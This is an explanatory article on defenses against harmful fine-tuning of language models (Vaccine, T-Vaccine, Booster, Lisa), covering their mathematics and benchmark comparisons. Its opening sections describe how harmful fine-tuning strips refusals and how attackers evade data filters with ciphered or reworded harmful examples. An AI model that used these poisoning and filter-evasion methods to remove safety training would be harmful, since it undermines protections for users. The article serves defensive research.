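# Georgia Tech's defenses against harmful fine-tuning: Vaccine, Lisa, Booster and Antidote

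## How fine-tuning removes safety training, and how defenses are scored

Harmful fine-tuning is the further training of a language model on data that includes harmful examples, after which the model answers dangerous requests that it used to refuse. The problem most affects companies that sell fine-tuning as a service. A customer uploads examples of the behavior it wants, and the company trains its own model on them and hosts the result. In October and November 2023, several research groups independently reported that this kind of training can remove a model's refusals. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) lists five such reports, and in one of them 100 malicious examples were enough.

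From early 2024, Tiansheng Huang, Ling Liu and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology published a series of defenses that a provider could use. *Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024) hardens the model before any customer fine-tunes it, while *Lisa* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) changes the customer's training run. Both papers appeared at NeurIPS 2024. *Antidote* (Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2024; ICML 2025), developed with Dolby Laboratories, repairs models that fine-tuning has already damaged. *Booster* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024; ICLR 2025) again hardens the model in advance. *Targeted Vaccine* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, October 2024) describes a fifth method, T-Vaccine, which is a lighter variant of Vaccine. Guozhi Liu of South China University of Technology led that work, with Huang as a coauthor.

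### Two rounds of training

A language model's behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the text its trainers want. The gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest, so each training step moves the weights the opposite way. The learning rate sets how far each step goes. An epoch is one full pass over the training examples. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model this way on prompts paired with the answers the trainer wants. LoRA saves memory by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of added ones, called an adapter. All five papers use LoRA.

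A provider trains the model in at least two stages. In the alignment stage, it trains the model to refuse harmful requests, using alignment data that pairs harmful prompts with safe answers. In the fine-tuning stage, it trains that model on whatever the customer uploaded. Huang and colleagues give two reasons why providers usually don't restore lost safety by repeating the safety training afterwards: alignment datasets are large, so the cost would recur with every customer, and the extra training may undo some of the fine-tuning the customer paid for.

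### What the customer controls

All five papers share a threat model, meaning a set of assumptions about what each side can do. The customer uploads *n* examples, and a share *p* of them pair a harmful prompt with a harmful answer. With *n* = 1,000 and *p* = 0.1, the upload contains 100 harmful examples. The customer controls only the data. The provider chooses the training algorithm, learning rate and number of epochs, and may filter or alter the data before training. Defending a model is much easier in this setting than when a developer publishes the weights, because anyone who downloads them can train the model for as long as they like. The survey is openly pessimistic about defenses in that case.

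The customer may not intend any harm. Huang (2025) gives the example, in conference slides for *Booster*, of a customer who builds a romantic chat companion from sample conversations, one of which recommends keeping $100 that someone else lost in the street. Huang and colleagues think such careless uploads are more common than deliberate ones. But they also describe a hostile customer who poisons the model, prompts it for harmful answers and then blames the provider, whose servers delivered them.

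Filtering harmful examples out of the fine-tuning data is worth doing, but it doesn't remove the need for a second defense. The survey reports that providers such as OpenAI and Google adopted filters after the first attacks. Huang and colleagues tested a moderation model, a classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe, and it missed 7.71% of harmful examples while wrongly flagging 3.64% of harmless ones. On an upload of 5,000 examples with *p* = 0.1, those rates would let through about 39 harmful examples and discard about 164 harmless ones. In the experiments for Lisa, Huang and colleagues applied the same filter before ordinary fine-tuning. The share of unsafe answers dropped from 46.2% to 35.0% at *p* = 0.1, but only from 46.2% to 41.2% at *p* = 0.5.

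Those figures also apply only when the attacker makes no effort to hide. The survey describes attackers who first teach the model a cipher using innocent text, then upload harmful examples written in that cipher. Others reword harmful examples until the filter passes them. Other attacks use only benign data, chosen or reworded so that training on it weakens refusals, although they are weaker than training on harmful data. For these reasons, the papers treat the harmful and harmless parts of an upload as inseparable.

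### What changes inside the model

In the experiments for Booster, Huang and colleagues took a safety-trained copy of Llama2-7B, a 2023 model from Meta with seven billion weights, and trained it on either purely harmful data or a harmless task. The share of unsafe answers rose as training continued on the harmful data, but barely changed with the harmless task. They also tracked the loss on unseen harmful examples, which fell along with the loss on the training examples. This is a problem for providers because a model can become willing to help with topics that a customer's harmful examples don't cover.

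As the model learns from the customer's data, it also forgets its alignment training. For Vaccine, Huang and colleagues measured the model's loss on the original alignment data after customer fine-tuning and found that it rose with the harmful ratio *p*. They also measured how far the model's embeddings (the lists of numbers that each attention layer produces as the model processes a text) had moved for the same data, and found that this distance grew with *p* too. They named this movement harmful embedding drift and identified it as the cause of the broken refusals.

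That is a stronger conclusion than the measurements support. Drift and unsafe answers rise together, which would happen if drift caused the unsafe answers, but also if something else caused both. The later survey more cautiously calls drift "a plausible reason" and leaves open whether every harmful fine-tuning attack produces it. Whether drift is the cause matters in practice because Vaccine, T-Vaccine and Lisa try to preserve what the model learned in safety training, while Booster and Antidote target the harmful knowledge.

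### The two measures

Each experiment produces two scores. The harmful score is the percentage of the model's answers to unseen harmful prompts that a moderation model flags as unsafe. Fine-tune accuracy is the model's score on the customer's own task. A good defense lowers the harmful score while keeping accuracy close to that of what the papers call the SFT baseline, which uses SFT for both the safety training and the customer's training, with no defense added.

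Four public datasets stand in for the customer's task:

- SST2 asks whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative.
- AGNEWS asks for the topic of a news item.
- GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems in words.
- AlpacaEval consists of open-ended instructions, and GPT-4 rates the answers.

They differ a lot in difficulty. Llama2-7B reached about 94% on SST2 after ordinary fine-tuning in the Vaccine experiments and about 23% on GSM8K.

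The harmful material comes from BeaverTails, a public collection of harmful prompts with both safe and harmful answers. It supplies the alignment data, the customer's harmful examples, the harmful examples that some defenses train on, and the test prompts. Its creators also built the moderation model that grades the answers, the same one that missed 7.71% of harmful examples when used as a filter. The researchers use different examples for each purpose, but Huang explicitly assumes that the provider's harmful data has the same distribution as the attacker's. A real provider would have to guess what kind of harm was coming, so this set-up favors any defense that trains on harmful data.

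Harmful scores also have sampling error. The Vaccine experiments used 500 test prompts, which gives a score near 50 a margin of error of roughly four points either way. Booster and Antidote used 1,000, for a margin of about three. Small differences between methods in a single run are therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

### Why accuracy does not reveal the damage

A provider that checked only accuracy on the customer's task would miss the problem. In the Lisa experiments on SST2, raising *p* from zero to 0.3 increased the baseline's harmful score from 34.6 to 53.6, while accuracy was 95.3% at both values. In the Vaccine experiments, the harmful score rose from 48.6 at *p* = 0 to 60.0 at *p* = 0.2, with accuracy at 94.2% both times.

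Accuracy was even more misleading in the Booster experiments. The harmful score rose from 1.3 with clean data to 61.7 at *p* = 0.2, while accuracy improved from 81.5% to 92.9%. Huang and colleagues suspect that the safety-trained model had learned to refuse even harmless questions, and that this lowered the baseline's accuracy on clean data. A provider looking only at accuracy would have concluded that the poisoned upload made the better model, and would have needed a separate safety test on the finished model to discover the harm.

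### Three points at which to act

The 2024 survey sorts defenses by whether the provider applies them during alignment, during fine-tuning, or after fine-tuning but before deployment. For the provider, the choice is largely about cost. Safety training happens once, and every customer's model starts from the result, so the extra cost of an alignment-stage defense is spread over all of them. A defense in either later stage adds a cost to every request, but it can use information that isn't available during alignment. An alignment-stage defense has to anticipate customer data the provider hasn't seen, whereas Lisa runs during fine-tuning on the actual data and Antidote works on the damaged model itself.

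The methods also differ in the data they require.

| Method | Stage | Alignment data | Harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | Alignment | Yes | No |
| T-Vaccine | Alignment | Yes | Yes, 200 examples to choose which layers to train |
| Booster | Alignment | Yes | Yes, 5,000 examples by default |
| Lisa | Fine-tuning | Yes, and again during each customer's training | No |
| Antidote | Post-fine-tuning | Yes, for ordinary safety training beforehand | Yes, 2,000 examples for the repair |

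The survey lists T-Vaccine among the methods that use only alignment data, but in the T-Vaccine paper, Liu and colleagues set aside 200 harmful examples for choosing layers. This requirement is modest because so much harmful data is already public, but it means that only Vaccine and Lisa need no harmful dataset.

Besides defenses, the survey covers attacks, studies of why fine-tuning breaks refusals, and evaluation methods. Its suggestions for further research include better data filters, defenses that span several stages, more efficient training and a standard benchmark. The original literature search ended in September 2024. The revised version lists nearly forty defenses, the latest from February 2026, and adds a fourth stage before the others, pre-training, when a developer can remove dangerous material from the text the model first learns from. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle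 of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from outside Georgia Tech, uses the same basic division of defenses into before, during and after fine-tuning.

### Scores from different papers do not compare

The harmful scores in the five papers can't be compared directly to find the best defense. The SFT baseline uses no defense, so its score should be similar in every paper, but it varies. These are the baseline results for Llama2-7B on SST2, all after 20 epochs of customer training. Adapter rank measures the size of the LoRA adapter.

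| Paper | *n* | Learning rate | Adapter rank | Harmful score, *p* = 0 | Harmful score, *p* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | 1,000 | 0.00001 | 8 | 48.6 | 55.2 |
| Lisa | 5,000 | 0.00001 | 8 | 34.6 | 51.6 |
| Booster | 1,000 | 0.00001 | 32 | 1.3 | 33.7 |
| Antidote | 5,000 | 0.0001 | 256 | 52.3 | 79.0 |
| T-Vaccine | 1,000 | 0.00001 | 8 | 1.0 | 30.9 |

Some of the spread comes from differences in dataset size and learning rate. With *p* fixed, more examples mean more harmful ones and more training steps. In the Booster paper, the baseline rises from 13.6 at *n* = 500 to 75.3 at *n* = 2,500 with *p* = 0.1. The Antidote paper uses a learning rate ten times that of the others, so the same data can change the model more.

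In the *p* = 0 column, where the fine-tuning data is clean, the model almost never gave an unsafe answer in the Booster and T-Vaccine experiments, but did so about half the time in the Antidote experiments. Clean fine-tuning does not seem to be the cause, because the harmful score was already 52.8 when Huang and colleagues trained on GSM8K at a learning rate so small that the model learned almost nothing. Safety training had evidently left the model giving unsafe answers about half the time, even before fine-tuning. Booster and T-Vaccine both took their alignment data from an enriched version of BeaverTails, which is probably a large part of why their models start with harmful scores near zero.

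Other gaps are harder to explain. At *n* = 1,000, the baseline scores 44.7 in the Lisa paper and 55.2 in the Vaccine paper, though both use the same learning rate, number of epochs, batch size and adapter rank. Even within the Lisa paper, the baseline at *n* = 5,000 and *p* = 0.1 scores 51.6 in the main comparison and 46.2 in the filtering experiment.

Scores for the same defense also vary between papers. At *p* = 0.1, Vaccine scores 48.2 in its own paper, 28.3 in the Booster paper and 80.0 in the Antidote paper. In their survey, Huang and colleagues decline to say which kind of defense works best against which attack because the published tests differ too much. Li and colleagues make the same complaint about the wider field.

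The gap between a defense and the baseline in the same experiment is more useful, but it should be read against how much the harmful data raised the baseline's score. Going from clean data to *p* = 0.1 raises the baseline's harmful score by 6.6 points in the Vaccine paper and by 32.4 in the Booster paper. A defense that lowered the score by seven points would cancel the whole effect of the harmful data in the Vaccine experiment, but only about a fifth of it in the Booster experiment.

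## Hardening the model before users fine-tune it: Vaccine, T-Vaccine and Booster

A provider that defends a model during the alignment stage has to prepare it for uploads the provider has never seen. Vaccine, T-Vaccine and Booster do this by simulating some of the damage during safety training, so that the model learns weights that withstand it. Vaccine and T-Vaccine simulate a shift in the model's internal representations, while Booster simulates a training step on harmful data. The provider then fine-tunes each customer's model in the ordinary way.

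### Harmful embedding drift

Vaccine is a response to harmful embedding drift, which Huang and colleagues explain by looking at what fine-tuning does to a single layer.

Suppose a layer multiplies its input *x* by a weight matrix *W*, giving the output *Wx*. Fine-tuning changes the matrix to *W* + Δ*W*, so the output becomes *Wx* + Δ*Wx*. The extra term Δ*Wx* is the drift. It can occur even if the customer's data doesn't contain *x*, because the same matrix processes every prompt, including the harmful ones the model has learned to refuse.

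With ordinary safety training, drift began to rise at about step 1,000 of customer fine-tuning, and the loss on the alignment data rose after about 1,500 steps. Both stayed lower in a model trained with Vaccine.

### How Vaccine works

The provider can't know which way the embeddings will drift, so Vaccine prepares the model for the worst case. The training objective is a min-max problem:

min over *w* of [ max over ‖*ε*‖ ≤ *ρ* of *L*(*w*, *ε*) ]

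Here *w* is the model's weights, *ε* is a shift added to the outputs of its layers, and *L* is the average loss on the alignment data with that shift in place. The inner part finds the shift that raises this loss the most. The bound *ρ* limits the shift's total size, since an unlimited shift could ruin any model. The outer part adjusts the weights so that the model gives safe answers despite the shift.

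Finding the exact worst shift would be slow, so Huang and colleagues approximate it. For a small shift, the change in the loss is roughly proportional to the gradient at each layer's output, and the most damaging shift of a given size points along that gradient. For layer *l*, this gives:

*ε*ₗ = *ρ* × *g*ₗ / ‖*g*‖

In this formula, *g*ₗ is the gradient at that layer's output and ‖*g*‖ is the length of all the layers' gradients joined into one vector. If a model has two layers whose gradients have lengths 3 and 4, the joint length is √(3² + 4²) = 5. With *ρ* = 2, the first layer gets a shift of length 2 × 3/5 = 1.2 and the second gets 2 × 4/5 = 1.6. The shifts have a joint length of 2, the most that the bound allows, and the more sensitive layer gets the larger shift.

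Each training step needs two passes through the model:

1. The provider runs a batch of alignment data through the model and back to get the gradient at each layer's output, then computes the shifts.
2. The provider runs the same batch again with the shifts added, and uses the resulting gradient to update the weights.

The second pass roughly doubles the training time, from 0.37 to 0.73 seconds per step for Llama2-7B, but adds only about 0.1 GB of memory. Most of the extra time may be avoidable. In a variant that computes new shifts only once every 100 steps, training took 2% longer than SFT, and the harmful score was 51.0 instead of 50.4.

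### What Vaccine achieved

These are the harmful scores that Huang and colleagues reported for Llama2-7B:

| Customer data | SFT baseline | Vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| SST2, *p* = 0 | 48.6 | 42.4 |
| SST2, *p* = 0.05 | 52.6 | 42.8 |
| SST2, *p* = 0.1 | 55.2 | 48.2 |
| SST2, *p* = 0.2 | 60.0 | 56.6 |
| GSM8K | 68.4 | 65.0 |
| AlpacaEval | 67.8 | 54.0 |

Accuracy on SST2 at *p* = 0.1 was 93.8% with Vaccine and 94.4% for the baseline, so the customer lost little accuracy. But the gaps in the table overstate how well Vaccine protected the model from harmful data, because its harmful score was already 6.2 points lower than the baseline's after fine-tuning on clean data. Vaccine did work well with 5% harmful data, which raised the baseline's harmful score by 4.0 points over its clean-data level and Vaccine's by only 0.4. With 20% harmful data, the rise was 11.4 points for the baseline and 14.2 for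 Vaccine. The remaining gap of 3.4 points, both there and on GSM8K, is within the sampling error of a 500-prompt test.

Huang and colleagues ran a control experiment that replaced the computed shifts with random noise, and the results suggest that the direction of the shift matters. At a moderate noise level, the harmful score was 56.0 and accuracy fell to 73.8%, whereas Vaccine with *ρ* = 2 scored 49.0 with 93.6% accuracy. Much stronger noise lowered the harmful score to 16.6, but accuracy dropped to 46.6%, which is no better than guessing between two possible answers.

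The experiments on the bound are harder to reconcile with the theory. Raising *ρ* from 0.01 to 10 lowered the harmful score from 54.4 to 44.2 and lowered accuracy by about five points. But between *ρ* = 0.01 and *ρ* = 1, the loss on the alignment data after fine-tuning fell from 0.044 to 0.0075 while the harmful score stayed at 54.4. The closer fit to the alignment data did not make the model safer on new prompts, so preserving what it learned from that data is evidently not enough by itself.

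### T-Vaccine: disturbing fewer layers

Vaccine shifts the output of every layer. Liu and colleagues tested whether that was necessary by shifting only the early layers of Llama2-7B and varying how many they included. The harmful score was lowest, at 14.6, when they shifted about 20 layers, and rose to 23.8 when they shifted all 32. The last ten layers also had small gradients on harmful data, which suggested that gradient size could identify the layers that matter without trying every combination.

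T-Vaccine therefore chooses layers at random, with a higher probability for those with large gradients on harmful data. At regular intervals during safety training, the provider runs a batch of harmful examples through the model and measures the size of the gradient at each layer's output. A layer's probability is its gradient size divided by the total for all layers. In a three-layer model with gradient sizes of 6, 3 and 1, for example, the probabilities on a single draw would be 60%, 30% and 10%. At every training step, the provider draws a few layers (eight by default), applies Vaccine's two passes to them, and leaves the weights of the others unchanged.

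The provider doesn't need to store gradients and intermediate results for the unchanged layers, which cuts peak memory from 34.3 GB with Vaccine to 23.5 GB. That just fits on a 24 GB consumer graphics card such as Nvidia's RTX 4090.

T-Vaccine also gave lower harmful scores than Vaccine:

| Customer data (Llama2-7B) | SFT baseline | Vaccine | T-Vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, *p* = 0.1 | 30.9 | 23.8 | 15.0 |
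| SST2, *p* = 0.4 | 79.2 | 59.9 | 48.3 |
| AGNEWS, *p* = 0.1 | 34.1 | 27.5 | 9.6 |
| GSM8K, *p* = 0.1 | 69.7 | 34.3 | 18.0 |

With T-Vaccine, accuracy on SST2 at *p* = 0.1 was 92.4%, about the same as with Vaccine and 2.6 points below the baseline. The benefit varied a lot between models. On Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, T-Vaccine lowered the harmful score from 68.3 to 25.6. On Alibaba's Qwen2-7B, the baseline harmful score was only 2.6, which left almost no room for improvement.

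Most of the improvement over Vaccine probably comes from sparing the last layers. Simply shifting the first 20 layers gave almost the same score as T-Vaccine's weighted draw. Drawing five layers gave a score of 20.4, while drawing anywhere from eight to 17 gave scores between 14 and 16, so the main advantage of drawing only eight is lower memory use.

T-Vaccine doesn't save time, however. In *Pharmacist*, Liu, Mu and colleagues (2025) found that safety training on the same 11,604 examples took 3.0 hours with SFT, 6.0 with Vaccine and 7.3 with T-Vaccine. Their method trains a selector to pick the most useful alignment examples, and training on the 5,000 it chose cut these times by more than half.

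### Booster: making harmful training less effective

Booster targets the harmful training itself. Huang and colleagues use the term harmful perturbation for the change that one training step on harmful data makes to the weights. Each such step lowers the model's loss on harmful answers, making those answers more likely. The provider can't prevent these steps if harmful examples get past its filter, but it can look for weights from which each step lowers that loss only slightly.

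Booster's objective adds a penalty to the ordinary alignment loss:

*f*(*w*) + *λ* [ *h*(*w*) − *h*(*w*′) ], where *w*′ = *w* − *α* ∇*h*(*w*) / ‖∇*h*(*w*)‖

Here *f* is the loss on the alignment data, and *h* is the loss on a set of harmful examples that the provider holds. The gradient of the harmful loss is ∇*h*, and *w*′ is the weights after one simulated step on the harmful examples. Dividing by the gradient's length gives the step a fixed size, *α*. The expression in square brackets is how much that step lowers the harmful loss, and *λ* sets how heavily the provider penalizes that reduction. The defaults are *λ* = 5 and *α* = 0.1.

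Training needs the gradient of this objective, which raises a difficulty. The simulated step depends on *w*, so the exact gradient includes second derivatives of the harmful loss, and these are very expensive to compute for a large model. Huang and colleagues drop that second-order term by treating the simulated step as a fixed displacement. What remains is:

∇*f*(*w*) + *λ* [ ∇*h*(*w*) − ∇*h*(*w*′) ]

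Each training step now takes three passes. The first computes the gradient on a batch of alignment data, the second does the same on a batch of harmful data, and the third recomputes the harmful gradient at the simulated weights *w*′. The provider then combines the three gradients and updates the original weights.

### A toy example

As an illustration, imagine a model with a single weight *w* and a harmful loss of *w*²/2. Let *w* = 2, *α* = 0.1 and *λ* = 5. The gradient of the harmful loss equals *w*, which is 2. One simulated harmful step moves the weight to 1.9, and the harmful loss falls from 2 to 1.805. The penalty is 5 × 0.195 = 0.975, and its gradient is 5 × (2 − 1.9) = 0.5. (With only one weight, dropping the second-order term changes nothing.)

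Training moves the weight against the gradient, so the penalty pushes *w* down from 2 towards 0. The curve is flatter there, so a harmful step reduces the harmful loss by less, which is the penalty's aim. But the harmful loss is also lower there, so in this example the penalty achieves its aim by moving the model closer to the harmful answers.

Something similar happened in the real model, and Huang and colleagues call it "a strange phenomenon". Ordinary safety training raised Llama2-7B's loss on harmful answers from 1.58 to 3.92, while Booster raised it only to 1.74. During later fine-tuning on partly harmful data, the ordinary model's harmful loss dropped steeply. The Booster model's loss started lower but fell slowly, and after 2,000 steps it was well above the ordinary model's. The low starting loss didn't make the model unsafe before fine-tuning. On Gemma2-9B, the harmful score before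 fine-tuning was 0.7 with Booster and 1.5 with ordinary safety training.

TAR, a defense that another group released about a month before Booster, takes the more obvious approach of maximizing the harmful loss after the simulated step. When Huang and colleagues tried a similar term, the harmful loss exploded and the model repeated a single word whatever the prompt. *CTRAP* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) later used such a collapse as a defense. It trains the model so that harmful fine-tuning gradually destroys its general language ability, while harmless fine-tuning leaves that ability intact.

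### How well Booster works, and when it wears out

Huang and colleagues compared Booster with Vaccine and with Lisa, which acts during fine-tuning. These are the harmful scores for Llama2-7B:

| Customer data | SFT baseline | Vaccine | Lisa | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, *n* = 1,000, *p* = 0.1 | 33.7 | 28.3 | 23.7 | 8.3 |
| SST2, *n* = 1,000, *p* = 0.2 | 61.7 | 55.2 | 39.1 | 25.5 |
| SST2, *n* = 2,500, *p* = 0.1 | 75.3 | 73.8 | 51.5 | 50.9 |
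| AlpacaEval, *n* = 700 | 40.7 | 43.4 | 14.3 | 36.7 |

In the first row, Booster removed about three-quarters of the baseline's unsafe answers, with no loss of accuracy. It also lowered the score on newer models, from 64.3 to 11.2 on Gemma2-9B and from 25.5 to 1.6 on Qwen2-7B. On GSM8K it had almost no advantage over Vaccine. At *p* = 0.1, Booster scored 9.5 and Vaccine 10.5, against a baseline of 23.2.

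The lower rows involve more harmful training than the first, in which the model goes through 100 harmful examples 20 times. At *n* = 2,500, the model trains on 250 harmful examples, and half of its answers are unsafe. The AlpacaEval upload contains only about 70, but the provider trains on it for 100 epochs instead of 20, and Booster barely improves on the baseline. Booster reduces the effect of each harmful step, so an attacker can compensate with more steps. Lisa does much better on AlpacaEval, probably because it keeps returning to the alignment data during the customer's training.

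Safety training took 1.86 hours with Booster, compared with 0.54 for ordinary safety training (SFT) and 1.06 for Vaccine, and Booster needed 8.5 GB more memory than SFT. Booster harmed the model's general ability less than Vaccine did. When Huang and colleagues tested Gemma2-9B on GSM8K before any user fine-tuning, it solved 13.8% of the problems after SFT, 13.4% after Booster and 9.5% after Vaccine.

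### Settings that break Booster

Booster works only within a limited range of settings, and outside that range it can be much worse than no defense. The table gives harmful scores on SST2 at *p* = 0.1, where the baseline is 33.7.

| Setting | Values that work | Values that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated step size (*α*) | 0.01: 4.7; 0.1: 8.3 | 0.5: 72.4; 1: 78.0 |
| Penalty weight (*λ*) | 5: 8.3; 20: 5.2 | 1: 26.0; 50: 23.4; 100: 77.2 |
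| Number of harmful examples held by the provider | 50: 5.1; 5,000: 4.0 | 5: 65.9; 20: 54.0 |

The same table shows that 50 harmful examples work as well as 5,000, which is good news for providers. But providers can't detect a bad setting from accuracy. With a step size of 0.5, the customer's model was 92.7% accurate on SST2 but gave unsafe answers to 72.4% of harmful prompts.

Huang and colleagues suggest that too large a step no longer resembles real harmful training, and that too heavy a penalty stops the model from learning the safe answers. The toy example also suggests that the provider may in effect be teaching the model the harmful answers if the penalty's pull towards low harmful loss outweighs the alignment loss.

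These experiments also show roughly how much the results vary by chance. Setting either *λ* or *α* to zero turns Booster into SFT, so both runs should match the baseline of 33.7, but they scored 27.0 and 31.8. Booster with its default settings scored 8.3 in one experiment and 4.0 in another. Differences of a few points therefore mean little, but the failures in the table are far too large to be chance.

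A provider also has to choose the settings before it knows what its customers will upload. Huang and colleagues found that the best values differ between tasks, and they name this as a limitation of the method.

The results also depend on the alignment data. *Pharmacist* tested the defenses on models aligned with the full set of ordinary BeaverTails alignment examples and fine-tuned on GSM8K at *p* = 0.1. Booster scored 61.4, barely below the baseline's 62.5, while Vaccine scored 52.0 and T-Vaccine 54.6. The baseline scored 57.5 even with clean customer data. With a refusal dataset from the RepNoise project, which also supplied the data for the original Booster experiments, that score dropped to 2.3. Booster slows the loss of refusals, so it probably does little for a model that never learned to refuse reliably.

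### Combining Vaccine and Booster

Because Vaccine changes how the provider computes the alignment loss and Booster adds a separate penalty, a provider can use both at once. The combined method needs four passes per training step, two for Vaccine's shifted alignment loss and two for Booster's harmful gradients. Huang and colleagues tested it with only 500 alignment examples instead of the usual 5,000. Averaged over five upload sizes from 500 to 2,500, the harmful score was 41.2 for the combination, 45.1 for Booster and 62.1 for Vaccine. The combination had the lowest score at every size, but its lead over Booster was only three to six points, about the difference between repeated runs of the same method. At the largest upload size, it still scored 68.7. Enlarging the alignment set helped Booster much more than adding Vaccine did. At an upload size of 1,000, Booster alone scored 26.6 with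 500 alignment examples. Adding Vaccine lowered that score to 23.8, while using 5,000 alignment examples lowered it to 8.3.

In September 2026, Akram, Yenugu and colleagues at the University of Louisville tested a similar hybrid in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B on 500 harmful examples, then gave it ten harmful prompts and rated the answers with OpenAI's moderation tool from 0 to 1, where lower is safer. The hybrid averaged 0.315, Booster alone 0.401 and Vaccine alone 0.411. Booster alone still refused five of the ten prompts, while Vaccine refused three and the hybrid two.

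Akram and colleagues suggest that Vaccine's shifts mainly make the content of answers safer, while Booster's penalty mainly preserves refusals. They acknowledge that ten prompts are far too few to establish this. The difference between five refusals and two is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.35), and a second run of the same hybrid kept four refusals instead of two. They also didn't test an undefended model, so their results can't show whether any of the three defenses helped.

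The comparison is also less informative because the hybrid combined a much stronger version of Vaccine with a version of Booster that may have had almost no effect. Akram and colleagues set Booster's penalty weight to 0.001. The original default is 5, and in the original experiments even a weight of 0.1 gave about the same harmful score as no penalty. They also applied Vaccine's bound to each layer separately. In the two-layer example above, both layers would get a shift of 2 instead of 1.2 and 1.6, and across 32 layers the total shift would be more than five times as large as Vaccine allows for the same *ρ*.

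## Protecting the model during and after fine-tuning: Lisa and Antidote

The protection from Vaccine and Booster can wear off during a customer's training because the provider stops using the alignment data once safety training ends. Lisa keeps returning to that data throughout the customer's training. Antidote leaves both rounds of training unchanged and removes weights from the finished model.

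### Alternating between two datasets

The simplest form of Lisa, which Huang and colleagues call Bi-State Optimization, splits the customer's training into two phases. The provider trains the model on alignment data for *K*₁ steps, then on the customer's data for *K*₂ steps, and repeats the cycle until training ends. The goal is one set of weights that does well on both datasets:

min over *w* of [ *f*(*w*) + *u*(*w*) ]

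Here *f* is the loss on the alignment data, and *u* is the loss on the customer's upload, including any harmful examples in it.

Alignment steps don't teach the customer's task, so they add to the cost of every request. If the provider divides the steps evenly, it has to train for twice as long to give the customer's data the same number of steps. A split of 100 alignment steps to 900 customer steps adds only 11%, but it also gives much less protection. These are the harmful scores for Llama2-7B on SST2, with 5,000 examples and *p* = 0.1:

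| Alignment steps / customer steps | Harmful score |
|---|---|
| 1,000 / 0 | 34.0 |
| 900 / 100 | 37.3 |
| 700 / 300 | 42.2 |
| 500 / 500 | 46.0 |
| 300 / 700 | 46.4 |
| 100 / 900 | 48.4 |
| 0 / 1,000 (SFT) | 51.6 |

To find out why, Huang and colleagues measured how far the weights moved between the end of one phase and the end of the next. This is different from harmful embedding drift. The weights moved least with the 900/100 split, which also kept the alignment loss lowest. With few alignment steps, the alignment loss rose sharply during training. Huang and colleagues conjecture that large movements take the model to weights that suit only one of the two datasets.

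### The proximal term

Lisa keeps the alternation but adds a penalty for moving far from the weights at which the previous phase ended. Let *w*ₜ be the weights at the end of a customer phase and *v*ₜ the weights at the end of an alignment phase. Each cycle then consists of two sub-problems:

- Alignment phase: *v*ₜ₊₁ is the *w* that minimizes *f*(*w*) + (*ρ*/2) ‖*w* − *w*ₜ‖²
- Customer phase: *w*ₜ₊₁ is the *w* that minimizes *u*(*w*) + (*ρ*/2) ‖*w* − *v*ₜ₊₁‖²

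The second part of each expression, the proximal term, pulls the weights back towards the last checkpoint, more strongly the further they have moved from it. *ρ* sets the strength of this pull and is unrelated to the bound of the same name in Vaccine. By default, *ρ* is 1 and the phases last 100 and 900 steps. Each step takes about 8% longer than in SFT.

A model with a single weight illustrates the effect. Suppose the alignment loss is *w*²/2, which is lowest at 0, and the customer loss is (*w* − 5)²/2, which is lowest at 5. Their sum is lowest at 2.5. If the provider fully minimized each loss in turn without a penalty, the weight would jump between 0 and 5 forever. With *ρ* = 2, it eventually ends each alignment phase at 2 and each customer phase at 3. A larger *ρ* brings these endpoints closer to 2.5, but the weight takes more cycles to reach them, so a short training run can leave the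 model close to where it started.

Huang and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, the gradient of *f* at the end of the alignment phase and the gradient of *u* at the end of the customer phase eventually cancel out. Depending on the shape of the losses, this happens after finitely many cycles, at a geometric rate, or more slowly. The convergence theorem assumes that some sequence of checkpoints approaches a fixed point, and that the losses satisfy the Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz condition, which restricts how flat they can be near such a point. It also requires *ρ* to be larger than *L*, a limit on how quickly the gradients can change as the weights move. The theorem's bound becomes infinite as *ρ* falls towards *L*, which Huang and colleagues take as a reason why the proximal term is necessary.

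The guarantee is fairly weak, however, because it compares gradients at two different sets of weights. In the example with *ρ* = 2, the gradients are 2 and −2, so they cancel even though the weight keeps moving between 2 and 3. They would also cancel without a penalty, since both gradients are zero at the endpoints 0 and 5. The guarantee also requires exact minima of the sub-problems, but a provider stops each phase after a set number of steps. The experiments are better evidence for the proximal term than the theorem is.

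### What each part of Lisa contributes

Huang and colleagues tested the two parts of Lisa separately and the full method combined with Vaccine. The table gives averages for Llama2-7B on SST2 over five ratios of harmful data from 0 to 0.3.

| Method | Harmful score | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 48.28 | 95.32 |
| Alternation alone | 46.12 | 95.18 |
| Proximal term alone | 32.46 | 87.02 |
| Lisa | 39.58 | 94.75 |
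| Vaccine | 46.86 | 94.47 |
| Vaccine with Lisa | 32.86 | 93.97 |

The aligned model's average harmful score was roughly 34 before customer training, judging by the run that used only alignment data. Ordinary customer training therefore raised it by about 14 points, and Lisa prevented about nine of those. Most of the unsafe answers remaining with Lisa reflect the model's weak initial safety training.

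Alternation alone did little. VLGuard, an earlier defense that mixes alignment data into the customer's data, averaged 43.28, nearly three points better than alternation alone. The proximal term alone gave the lowest harmful score in the table, but it kept the model so close to its starting weights that the model learned almost nothing from the customer's data. The model still reached 87% accuracy on SST2, which is an easy task, but it solved only 4.2% of the problems on GSM8K, about the same as a model trained only on alignment data (4.3%).

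The full method has a milder form of this problem. On GSM8K, Lisa lowered Llama2-7B's harmful score from 52.3 to 36.8, but accuracy also fell, from 22.1% to 17.9%. In another experiment with the same default split, accuracy was 14.3%, and it rose to 18.7% when the provider spent 900 steps on alignment data and 100 on customer data. Huang and colleagues suggest that the proximal term ties the model to its starting weights when the alignment phases are very short, which could explain the surprising gain from fewer customer steps. The effect on accuracy also varied between models, with a fall from 6.6% to 2.4% on OPT-2.7B but a rise from 24.3% to 28.0% on Mistral-7B.

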